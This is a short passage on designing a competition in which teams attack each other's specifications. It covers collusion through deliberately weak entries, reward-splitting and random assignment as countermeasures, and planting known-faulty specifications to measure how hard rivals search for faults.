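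Collusion is another risk. A team could enter a second system with a deliberately weak specification, attack it and collect the points. Splitting a fixed reward among everyone who finds the same fault reduces the team's gain, particularly if the fault is obvious. Organisers could also assign specifications to rivals at random, which would stop everyone from attacking only the leaders.

A specification may go unbroken because it is adequate or because nobody tried hard to break it. Organisers could test how well rivals find faults by secretly adding specifications with known faults to the round. If rivals break 18 of 20, their failure to break another specification is reasonable evidence that it is adequate, at least for the kinds of faults the organisers planted. If they break only five, that failure is very weak evidence.
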